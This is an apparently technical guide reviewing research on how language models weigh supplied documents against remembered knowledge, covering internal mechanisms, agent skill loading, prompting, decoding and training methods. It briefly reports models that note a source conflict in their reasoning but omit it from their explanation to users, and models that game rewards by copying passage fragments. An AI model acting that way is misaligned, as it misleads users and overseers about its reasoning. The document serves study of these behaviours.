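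Each reply then needs one mark for whether it gives the document's answer, the remembered answer or neither, and another for whether it tells the user that the sources disagree. The first mark has to account correctly for alternative names and short surnames. A reply that repeats the document's false date but points out the conflict is still wrong, though it gives the user a reason to check.

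## Looking inside the network for the cause

A model that still answers from memory after someone alters the document may have missed the altered passage, or it may have found the passage and lost its content later. Anyone with the model's weights can look for the cause by recording the intermediate computations and changing some of them. Researchers have a plausible account of how memory overrides a document, but parts of it conflict with other findings, and it hasn't yet led to a reliable routine check.

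### How a transformer chooses the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the end of a question can fetch the word "Rome" from an earlier sentence. Its feed-forward part works on one position at a time and adds associations learned in training, such as the one between France and Paris. Both add their output to a running representation, called the residual stream:

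state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities.

Because the parts add their outputs together, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers a given word's score. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention heads add 4 to the score of "Rome", feed-forward layers add 3 to the score of "Paris", and the scores are otherwise equal. "Rome" then scores 1 higher, which makes it about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as "Paris". If the feed-forward layers added 5 instead, "Paris" would be about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome", even though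 the heads had copied "Rome" exactly as before.

The division of work is less clear in real networks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that carries a country's name to the final position and also helps turn it into the capital's name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) likewise finds heads that extract remembered facts about a subject. Augenstein reports an experiment in which removing most feed-forward neurons barely changed a model's predictions, although earlier work had assumed that these neurons hold most of its knowledge.

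### The proposed account of override

The best-known account comes from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*. It has four steps:

1. Some attention heads, called copying heads, find the relevant passage and copy its content to the position where the model is writing.
2. The network loses much of that content before the last layer.
3. Feed-forward layers late in the network add the remembered answer.
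4. The remembered answer gets the higher score, and the model writes it.

Sun and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked statements that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. For each attention head, they took the 10% of the document's tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely these resembled the word being written. For each feed-forward layer, they measured how much it changed the model's provisional word probabilities. On average, in answers with errors, the resemblance was lower than in truthful answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the later feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more.

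To test for causes, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers significantly more than the same treatment of neighbouring heads and layers. Disrupting these parts can therefore spoil a good answer, but a tenfold increase is so far outside normal operation that it provides little evidence about what caused the original errors. A more relevant test did the opposite, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers wherever an error seemed likely. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

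The evidence for the second step comes from a separate check of answers with errors. In 77.5 percent of cases, the model's attention had picked out a part of the document that GPT-4o judged relevant to the error. If that is right, the model usually fails after finding the passage, so rewriting the passage to make it easier to find would help less than one might expect.

But RAGTruth includes summaries and descriptions of data as well as answers to questions. An unsupported detail in a summary may be invented rather than remembered, so the study explains errors in general better than it explains cases where a model's memory overrides a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* stretches the account further by using it to explain almost the opposite failure, in which irrelevant passages make models abandon answers they had learned.

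Jin and colleagues' results also conflict with the third step. When they switched off feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, the early blocks had a large effect and the late ones had almost none. They propose that early feed-forward layers attach facts to the word "France", and that attention heads in later layers then retrieve either "Paris" from that word or "Rome" from the document. The two teams used different models and tasks, so both could be right about their own. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, in every model family they tested, the two answers' probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits either account, because it shows where in the network one answer becomes clearly more probable than the other, but not which components are responsible.

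### ParamMute

If late feed-forward layers supply the competing answer, silencing them should make the model follow the document more often. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *ParamMute*. They measured the share of neurons active in each feed-forward layer. The share was higher when the model's answer contradicted the document than when it agreed, mainly in layers 20 to 29. Silencing the eight layers with the largest difference made the contradicting answers less probable.

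The layers were chosen by comparing two groups of answers, but the model had given the answers in both groups without seeing a document. The comparison may therefore have picked out layers that are more active when the model misremembers something, whether or not those layers play a part in ignoring a document.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, is more realistic than most conflict tests because its documents are accurate and the model's memory is wrong. They asked the model each question five times without a document and kept the questions it answered the same way at least three times. From these, they selected the ones where two models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, both judged that the answer conflicted with the document. Human annotators agreed with these judgements about 90 percent of the time.

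The full method also trains the model to prefer the document. The table shows how often different versions gave each answer on the benchmark.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Document's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight selected layers silenced, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Eight selected layers silenced, with training | 69.5% | 6.2% |
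| Attention silenced in the same layers, with training | 68.4% | 6.8% |
| Random feed-forward layers silenced, with training | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Silencing the feed-forward layers gives most of the gain without any training, which is reasonable evidence that they contribute to remembered answers overriding the document. But once the model has been trained, silencing them barely increases its use of the document and removes fewer than one in a hundred remembered answers. Silencing attention instead works nearly as well, so the results don't show that feed-forward layers are the main cause.

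The gain looks much larger on ConFiQA, a benchmark of false documents, where the share of answers that follow the document rose from 15 to 70 percent. Another table in the same paper gives the starting figure as 23 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with documents reached 67 percent, so training probably accounts for most of this gain too.

The silenced layers do more than store competing answers. Silencing them without training raised the perplexity of the correct answer from about 7 to 47, even with the document in the context. Higher perplexity means the model assigned that answer a lower probability. When Huang and colleagues silenced ten layers instead of eight, the model gave the document's answer much less often.

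### Context heads and memory heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for single attention heads that favour one source. They gave small models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and measured how far each head pushed the output towards "Warsaw" or "London". In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, they found one that consistently favoured the remembered capital. Reversing its output raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26 to 86 percent and cut remembered answers from 43 to 4 percent.

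The same change failed on a broader set of facts, where the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mostly promoted geographical words, so the head may be more a store of geography than a general switch between memory and context.

Jin and colleagues extended the idea to eight models, naming "memory heads" that recall learned facts and "context heads" that retrieve facts from the prompt. Removing selected context heads raised the average share of capitals recalled from memory from 50 to 94 percent. Removing memory heads instead raised the share taken from the prompt to 89 percent, also from 50. They report that the method also worked for other kinds of facts and for longer documents.

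Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads can switch roles. They tested a small Gemma model on capitals, first with a single false sentence and then with a coherent passage supporting the same false answer. With the single sentence, switching off any one of four influential heads made the false answer more probable, by 11 to 18 percentage points. With the passage, switching off two of those same heads made it less probable, by 13 and 17 points. (The paper labels all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition a head whose removal helps the document is a memory head.)

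Replacing one sentence with a whole passage is more than the slight change in the conflict that Fouilhé and colleagues describe, but real documents vary at least that much. A head's effect evidently depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so a developer can't label a head once and then use its activity to measure document use.

Changes to several heads can also cancel out. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 3 percent. Switching off the most helpful head raised it to 12 percent and switching off three raised it to 24, but switching off ten raised it only to 14. Li and colleagues got better results by selecting only heads with a consistent effect across types of conflict. They ran the model once to record those heads' outputs, then added scaled copies of them in a second run. This steered six models towards either source, so some heads are consistent enough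 to be useful for control.

### How retrieved passages change the internal state

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied larger models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They recorded each model's internal state just before it began its answer, and compared the state when the model had no document with the state when it had a relevant passage, a similar but unhelpful one, or an unrelated one.

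Unrelated passages changed the final state most, and the model then usually declined to answer. On one set of trivia questions, Gemma declined 98 percent of those it had answered correctly without a passage. The figure was only 4 percent for the version without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At least on these questions, an irrelevant passage seems to have triggered refusal learned in instruction tuning without erasing the model's stored knowledge.

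Relevant passages changed the final state surprisingly little. In Llama 4, the states with and without a relevant passage were far apart in the early layers but close together near the end. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers rely increasingly on the model's memory, which limits how much documents can help with questions the model can't answer on its own.

The answers give reason to doubt this. With a relevant passage, Gemma got 65 percent of the "hard" trivia questions right, all of which it had got wrong without one. So the passage changed most of these answers, although it barely changed the internal state. Perhaps the state at that point mainly reflects whether the model is about to answer or decline, in which case it would look much the same for a right name as for a wrong one. Either way, a small change in the internal state is poor evidence that a model ignored its document.

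### Conflicts between pictures and memory

The most careful causal work on this question studies models that accept images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and asked about the subject either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B answered from memory instead of using the statement 2 percent of the time with the name and 83 percent with the picture. Most of the other models also relied more on memory with pictures, but the gap varied greatly between kinds of fact and was close to zero in Gemma 3 27B.

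In their explanation, the decisive step happens early in the network. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, attention links the name to the false statement, and this weakens the feed-forward layers that would normally add the remembered facts. The network needs more layers to recognise the tower from a picture, so the link forms too late to weaken them.

Paraselli and colleagues tested each part of this in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Blocking attention from the name to the false statement made the remembered answer much more likely. When they blocked it again but held the feed-forward outputs at their normal values, most of the effect disappeared, so the attention was acting mainly through the feed-forward layers. They also took the picture's representation from a late layer and inserted it at the first layer, which gave the model a recognised subject from the start.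 The rate of remembered answers then fell close to the rate for written names.

These tests are stronger evidence than a correlation or a tenfold increase, because each one targets a single step in the proposed cause and the last one repairs the failure. A developer whose users photograph a product and ask about it should test with photographs, because a model that follows the manual when the user types the product's name may not follow it when the user sends a picture. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't reliably remove this difference.

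### Whether internal signals can serve as a check

Internal evidence can separate causes that produce the same answer. It can show whether attention reached the right passage before the model answered from memory. It can also show which source the model used when the document and its memory agree. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true sentence about a capital and one false one, and it gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. By tracing the information, they found that the model was copying the capital from the true sentence, although its answers looked like recall.

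The causal tests, however, used only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and in most of them the answer was a single name or place. They don't show how a leading model handles a long report, or what happens when a model quotes the document in its written reasoning and then works from that quotation.

The best-developed method, from Sun and colleagues, isn't much better than simpler ones at detecting unsupported statements. Given one answer with an unsupported statement and one without, its score ranks the pair correctly 75 to 82 percent of the time on RAGTruth, depending on the model, compared with 68 to 75 percent for RAGAS, which needs only the text. Like other groundedness checks, neither would flag a remembered answer that happens to match the document.

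For now, a developer with access to the weights should still start by altering the document, and look inside the network only if the model keeps its own answer and the reason matters. To monitor an internal signal continuously, the developer could fit it using the results of those alterations as labels, then test it on other kinds of questions and documents. The signal is worth keeping only if it performs better than a judge that reads only the text, and it needs refitting whenever the model changes.

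## Changing how the document is supplied

People who can't retrain a model can still choose whether the model is given the document immediately or has to open it, how the document is named and described, how much other text surrounds it, and what the prompt asks for. If they run the model themselves, they can also change how it picks each word.

### Always present or opened on demand

A document that the software always loads takes up space even on tasks that don't need it. Letting the agent open it on demand saves that space, but the agent sometimes doesn't open it.

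Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, measured how often this happens, using eight models and 177 tasks. Each task came with a suitable skill, which the agent had to choose to open. The researchers also scored what share of the skill's requirements the agent met after opening it. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Opened the skill in Claude Code | Opened it in Codex | Requirements met after opening, Claude Code | Requirements met after opening, Codex |
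|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, so a developer whose model rarely opens documents could try different agent software first. Opus 4.8 opened the skill in 94 percent of these tasks in Claude Code, though it had opened none in the 40 smart-contract audits. The audit result was probably due more to those skills, or that kind of task, than to a general tendency to leave documents unopened.

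If the skill's text were pasted in, agents would not have to open it, but they would still ignore many of the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met 43.9 percent of the requirements across all its runs in Claude Code. That would rise to about 59 percent if pasted text worked as well as text the agent had opened. The same figures imply that the model met about 37 percent in the runs where it never opened the skill, even though the researchers had tried to remove requirements that a model would meet without it.

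The choice also depends on money. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of loading a 10,000-token skill at 3 to 15 cents. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 need a document of that length, and the agent opens it for 65 percent of those and none of the others. At 3 cents per load, pasting the document into every task costs $3.00. Opening it on demand costs about 20 cents, but the agent fails to open it in an average of 3.5 tasks that need it. Pasting is then worth the extra $2.80 if each of those failures costs more than about 80 cents.

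A compromise is to keep a short index in the context and let the model open pages as needed, as in the setup that produced Vercel's perfect score.

A document can also do harm when an agent uses it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, supplied skills for 87 tasks and told agents to use them. The average pass rate rose by 4.6 to 19.5 points across all nine combinations of model and agent software. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. For example, one task allowed any suitable method for scheduling exams, but its skills favoured integer programming, an exact but demanding technique. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them, while GPT-5.5 used the skills and passed all three. With only three runs per condition, chance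 probably explains some of the 32 reversals, but a developer should still check that a document helps before pasting it into every session.

### Names and descriptions

Gao, Li and colleagues found that of 55,315 public skills, 26.4 percent had no description and another 17.7 percent had one shorter than 20 tokens.

Lee and colleagues also shortened the descriptions of 600 skills and tested them in Claude Code. Sixty-four of the original descriptions never led the agent to open the skill. Of the other 536, only 252 still worked after the first round of shortening, and the rest needed some or all of their old text back. Some of those failures may have been ordinary variation between runs, since the tests didn't repeat identical trials. Even so, anyone who trims a description to save tokens should test it in the real agent.

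In a large collection, a search system usually picks the candidates before the agent sees any. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such systems with 75 requests and about 80,000 skills, and measured how often a skill the task needed came first in the results. This accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when the systems could search only names and descriptions instead of the full text. The best of these systems dropped from 68 to 24 percent.

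A description that gives only a skill's topic may not identify the right skill, because many skills cover the same topic. In one example, "transcribes audio" would describe both the right skill, which transcribes recordings on the user's own computer and returns timestamps, and another that sends them to a cloud service.

Better descriptions recovered much of the loss. When a language model rewrote them from the full text, the best system's accuracy rose from 24 to 61 percent. However, the researchers rewrote only the descriptions of the correct skills, which may have made them stand out among thousands of vaguer ones. The experiment also tested how well a search engine finds skills, not whether an agent decides to open them, and an agent choosing among ten skills has a much easier task. A developer with a large collection should make the full text searchable. For a small collection, descriptions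 that state how each document differs from the others and when to use it are probably enough.

The same applies to files inside a skill. Cheng, Huang and colleagues advise skill writers to link each reference to the step that needs it, stating where the file is, when to consult it and how to use it. They derived this advice by comparing published skills and the runs that used them, so the evidence is correlational.

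In another experiment that comes closer to testing it, they used 41 tasks with at least three skills each, kept the skills the same, and changed only the instructions for using them. Specifying the order of use raised the pass rate by 0.8 to 8.1 points over a general instruction to use the skills. Dividing the work into stages, each with named skills and an objective, raised it by 3.3 to 11.4 points. The researchers wrote these plans by hand for each task, so part of the gain may come from having a plan at all. Someone writing a general manual can't plan each reader's task.

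Most other advice on writing skills has even less evidence behind it. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, turned recommendations from 29 online sources into a list of 26 faults, and found at least one in more than 99 percent of 238 popular skills. With so many possible faults, having at least one is little evidence of whether agents can use a skill.

### Position

The best-known result on position, now mainly of historical interest, comes from the 2024 paper *Lost in the Middle*. It reported that models do best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it is in the middle. For GPT-3.5, the drop was more than 20 points. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that attention gives more weight to text at either end regardless of its meaning.

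Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave each model 20 documents, moved the one with the answer between five positions, and asked 500 questions at each position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Two points is about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five scores, so it may explain much of the gap in the large models. The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. In a further test, DeepSeek models that reasoned in writing before answering had scores that varied less between positions.

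However, *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were still least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The models had to find a single sentence in a longer text, which may be harder than finding one document among 20. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which position made little difference with realistic search results, where position affects misleading passages in the same way as useful ones.

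A developer who knows which document is most important can easily put it first or last, but this probably won't help much with a large current model.

### Length

Length is a more serious problem, because it can lower accuracy even when the model finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent.

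Added distance between the facts and the question hurt performance even when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the irrelevant text. Llama's score at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97 to 47 percent. The researchers suggest that training leaves models less able to work across long distances.

Larger models lost fewer points. With blank space as the filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. The published results for Claude are identical for two tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.

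More recent models have trouble at much greater lengths. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The typical model's average score was 24.3 percent lower on inputs up to a million tokens than on inputs up to 128,000. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the software cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's context window. The loss was only 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the most stable model, but GPT-5.2's score for answering questions fell from 75 to 31. The size of a model's context window is therefore a poor guide to how much text it can use well.

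A longer context can also strengthen the influence of memory. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, chose questions that a model always answered the same way from memory. They then supplied a passage that either agreed or disagreed with that answer, and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The model gave the passage's answer more often when the passage agreed with its memory, and this gap grew with context length, to as much as 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. When the passage disagreed, the model also gave its remembered answer more often as the context grew.

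Fu and colleagues tested only two small, old models for this, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which seemed to rely more on memory as they added irrelevant passages. But more text doesn't always have this effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a 2022 experiment in which models almost stopped relying on memory when they received many passages supporting the same answer. The effect probably depends on whether the extra text supports the document or dilutes it.

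The remedy is to supply the relevant chapter instead of the whole manual, and to cut what the model doesn't need. Gao, Li and colleagues classified 15,107 paragraph-level items from 90 skills and found that only 38.5 percent gave instructions, while most of the rest were background and examples. They shortened the main text of 600 skills by an average of 39 percent, moving some of the background and examples into files that the agent could open when needed. The agents' results improved by only 2.8 percent, but at a lower cost. Cutting can also remove the passage that holds the answer, which is why Xia's models often did better with the full text when the search was weak.

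### Instructions about which source to use

The simplest instruction tells the model which source should take priority. It can have a very large effect, as the tests with a single false sentence showed. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to answer only from the retrieved text raised its accuracy by up to 23 points when the text differed from its memory or was irrelevant, but lowered it by up to 17 points when the text was correct and agreed with its memory.

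Most of that loss came from refusals. The researchers sampled questions that models got wrong under the strict instruction but right under looser ones. In 52 to 98 percent of them, depending on the model and the questions, the model had replied "I don't know" although the answer was in the text. Llama 3.1 models also made the opposite mistake. When every passage was irrelevant, they gave the correct reply, "I don't know", much less often as the number of passages grew.

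The strict wording makes sense for questions about a company's refund policy, where a refusal is usually better than an answer from memory. For general questions, it might be better to tell the model to prefer the document, use memory only for what the document doesn't cover, and say which parts of the answer came from memory. Wu and colleagues tested the first two of these instructions but not the third. Their models are old, so a developer should measure refusals again on the model in use.

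### Quoting before answering

Asking the model to quote the relevant passage first can turn a long task into a short one. In the version that Du and colleagues tested, the model first recites the evidence from the long text. A second prompt contains only that recitation and the question.

For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy on maths problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the input had 26,250 tokens of padding. Accuracy also rose from 70.6 to 76.2 percent with no padding, so the shorter input doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two sets of questions about documents, but didn't improve on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

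The method fails when the recitation is wrong or incomplete, because the model cannot recover what is missing from the second prompt. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method made their open models worse on the document questions, where those models often failed to find the evidence. The method also requires a second call to the model.

Many people instead ask for a quotation and an answer in the same reply. This is cheaper, but the long text stays in the context, so these results don't show how well it works. A practical benefit is that software can check whether the quotation appears word for word in the document. If it doesn't, the developer can reject the answer or ask again.

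### Listing what the document changes

You can also ask the model to list, before answering, where the document differs from what it would otherwise have said. For the briefing on code-breaking, a good list would include "the factoring record is 896 bits, not 829".

There seem to be no published measurements of how well this works. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* gives a reason to try it, because some models note a conflict in their reasoning and then leave it out of their explanation to the user. However, in every model tested, answers that pointed out a conflict were much more likely to follow the model's memory. This is only an association, and a model may mention conflicts more often when it is already going to reject the document. But asking for a list could conceivably make a model reject the document more often.

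A safer method is to ask the question with and without the document in separate conversations and compare the answers. The first answer then can't influence the second, and the developer doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of how it would have answered without the document.

### Context-aware decoding

Someone who can read the model's probabilities can strengthen the document's influence without changing the prompt. Context-aware decoding calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the document and once without it, and favours the words that the document made more likely:

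score(word) = (1 + a) × log P(word | document, question) − a × log P(word | question)

The software then turns the scores back into probabilities. The number *a* sets how strong the adjustment is, and when *a* is zero, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose a briefing gives the factoring record as 896 bits, and the model is choosing between "896" and "829". For simplicity, treat each number as one word. The probabilities are invented:

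| Word | Without the document | With the document | After decoding with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 829 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With *a* = 1, the score for "896" is 2 × ln 0.40 − ln 0.10 ≈ 0.47, and the score for "829" is 2 × ln 0.60 − ln 0.90 ≈ −0.92. The difference is 1.39, which makes "896" four times as likely as "829". The document raised the odds of "896" from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, and the method applies that factor a second time. With *a* = 0.5, the probability of "896" would be about 0.62.

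The formula has no term for whether the document is right. If the briefing had wrongly given the figure as 912 bits and produced the same probabilities, the adjustment would have moved the model from favouring the correct figure it remembered, by 60 to 40, to favouring the false one, by 80 to 20.

It can also make odd words more likely. A third word might have a probability of 0.0001 without the document and 0.01 with it. With *a* = 1, it would have about a one-in-three chance of being chosen, although its probability was very low both times. Software that uses the method should therefore exclude words whose probability is very low even with the document.

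The method needs two calculations for every word, which roughly doubles the computing work if the document is short. It also needs probabilities that most closed models don't provide. It makes most sense for a collection of reliable documents, with *a* chosen by testing on both correct and incorrect documents.

### An order for trying these measures

The first step, before changing anything, is to give the model the exact passage on its own. If it still fails, a better description or a shorter context won't help. If it succeeds, it makes sense to start with the measures that get the document to the model, because instructions about sources can't help with a page the model never opened. It is best to change one thing at a time and retest on the same questions.

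1. *Delivery.* Paste in a short document that most tasks need. For a longer one, keep an index in the context. Retest by checking the saved input or the rate at which the agent opens the right page.
2. *Descriptions.* State what each document covers, when to use it and how it differs from its neighbours, and link each reference to the step that needs it. Retest the opening rate, including on tasks where the agent should leave the document closed.
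3. *Length and position.* Remove irrelevant text, then put the most important passage first or last. Retest against the score with the exact passage, and check that the cuts haven't removed any answers.
4. *Source instruction.* State which source wins and what to do when the document is silent. Retest with correct, incorrect and irrelevant documents, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
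5. *Quotation.* Have the model extract the evidence, then answer from the extract alone. Retest both the accuracy of the quotations and the accuracy of the answers.
6. *Decoding.* If the model still prefers its memory and the probabilities are available, try context-aware decoding with a small *a*. Retest with false documents before raising it.

Repeated adjustments can fit the original set of questions, so the final setup needs testing on a fresh set. Removing the earlier changes one by one can then show which are still useful. A strict instruction to answer only from the document may have helped with a 200-page manual but do nothing except cause refusals once the model is reading two pages.

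## Training a model to consult or absorb a document

The measures so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone who can train the model can make it rely more on the text it is given, which suits facts that change, such as prices. Or they can train a document's content into the weights, so that the model acts on it even when the document is not in the context. AI companies do this with specifications, which state how their models should behave.

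### Rewarding reliance on supplied text

Careless fine-tuning can make a model ignore documents more often. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes experiments in which training a model on questions it could already answer strengthened its reliance on memory. A model can learn to give those answers without using the accompanying passage, so the training doesn't encourage it to use documents.

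*GRACE* (2026) reports a similar problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only for its final answers, the answers improved but the reasoning departed from the context more often, and its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for reasoning steps that the context supported improved both the answers and the faithfulness of the reasoning.

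Another remedy is to train on passages that contradict the model's memory, so that the model must read them to give the expected answer. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected about 30,000 facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions from them. Some of the 10,000 training examples stated the answer plainly, some required the model to combine up to four facts, some mixed in passages about other questions, and some stated false facts.

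For each question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer, and can earn up to three points. It gets one point if the short answer exactly matches the expected answer and another if it follows the required format. For the third, the software replaces the passage with the long answer and checks whether the model can still reach the right short answer. When the researchers rewarded only short answers, the model started copying fragments of the passage and lost its ability to write long answers.

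The model writes several responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a passage falsely states that Super Mario comes from Canada. One of the model's four responses is "Canada" and gets three points, while the other three are "Japan" and get only the one point for format. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so "Canada" gets an advantage of 1.73 and each "Japan" gets −0.58. Training then makes "Canada" more likely.

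Si and colleagues report that this raised the overall score of Llama 3 8B on 11 tasks by 22.6 percent, and that their trained models outscored GPT-4o. Part of that lead comes from tests in which a model is marked correct for following the passage even when the passage is false. On one set of questions, GPT-4o was 80 percent accurate with true passages and 43 percent accurate with false passages, where the expected answer was the false one.

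How often a model follows false passages is also a poor guide to how well it uses real ones. In the same study, after ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the false passages rose from 58 to 70 percent, but its accuracy on four sets of questions meant to represent real retrieval fell from 45 to 21 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards deference to the context more openly. A model judges whether the context supports each answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct", and its verdict is part of the reward. This improved results on a test where the context can contradict common knowledge, but slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. Such a reward makes sense for a company whose staff check every document, but it is a bad idea for a model that reads the open web, because leading models already adopt most false sentences they are given.

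### Training a model to judge the text

Training a model to resist false text can also make it resist correct text. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each of 1,000 questions, one with no added context and the others with a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. The hints took forms such as an answer key, a search result or a lecture note.

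The researchers then trained small models on pairs of responses, one correct and one misled, to make the correct one more likely. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B when the training prompts contained only misleading hints and when they covered all four versions equally.

| Training | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
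| Misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| All four versions | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

After training only on misleading hints, the model did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. It had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggested. The balanced training made the model just as resistant to misleading hints without harming its performance on correct ones.

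The damage was much smaller in the other trained model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct hints fell only from 98.1 to 95.4 percent. Adding a warning to the prompt, without any training, achieved most of the benefit. It raised Llama's accuracy with misleading hints to 62.0 percent and left its accuracy with correct ones at 77.2 percent. A developer should therefore try the warning first.

The test also can't show whether the models would accept a supplied fact they had no way to know, such as a company's change of chief executive last week. A good enough model can work out every answer in the test alone, and the balanced training prefers the same correct response whatever the context contains. That training suits maths problems with an answer key that may be wrong.

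When the document doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model should say so. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with the key information missing. Llama 3.1 8B answered in 49 percent of the cases where the information was missing, and declined in 9 percent of the cases where the answer was there. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 23 and 7 percent. Most models erred towards answering, sometimes by giving the right answer from memory.

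Training reduced one kind of error but increased the other, because adding examples of either answering or declining made the models do that too often. If the two kinds of example come from different datasets, a model can also learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the passage contains the answer. Using the same questions for both kinds avoids this.

All these methods place the text in the context, so they train a model to use a document but not to open one. One extension would be to reward agents on tasks they can complete only by opening a file to find a fact. Ordinary tasks would work less well, because an agent that guesses correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that looks the fact up.

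### Deliberative alignment

With a specification, the aim is for the model's conduct to depend on the document even when the document is absent. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety examples.
2. For each training request, it put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had a model answer. With the rules in view, the model referred to them in its written reasoning.
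3. A scoring model that could also see the rules rated the results, and OpenAI filtered the examples using those ratings.
4. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, namely the request, the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce the reasoning, the model had to learn the content of the rules.
5. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from the same scoring model.

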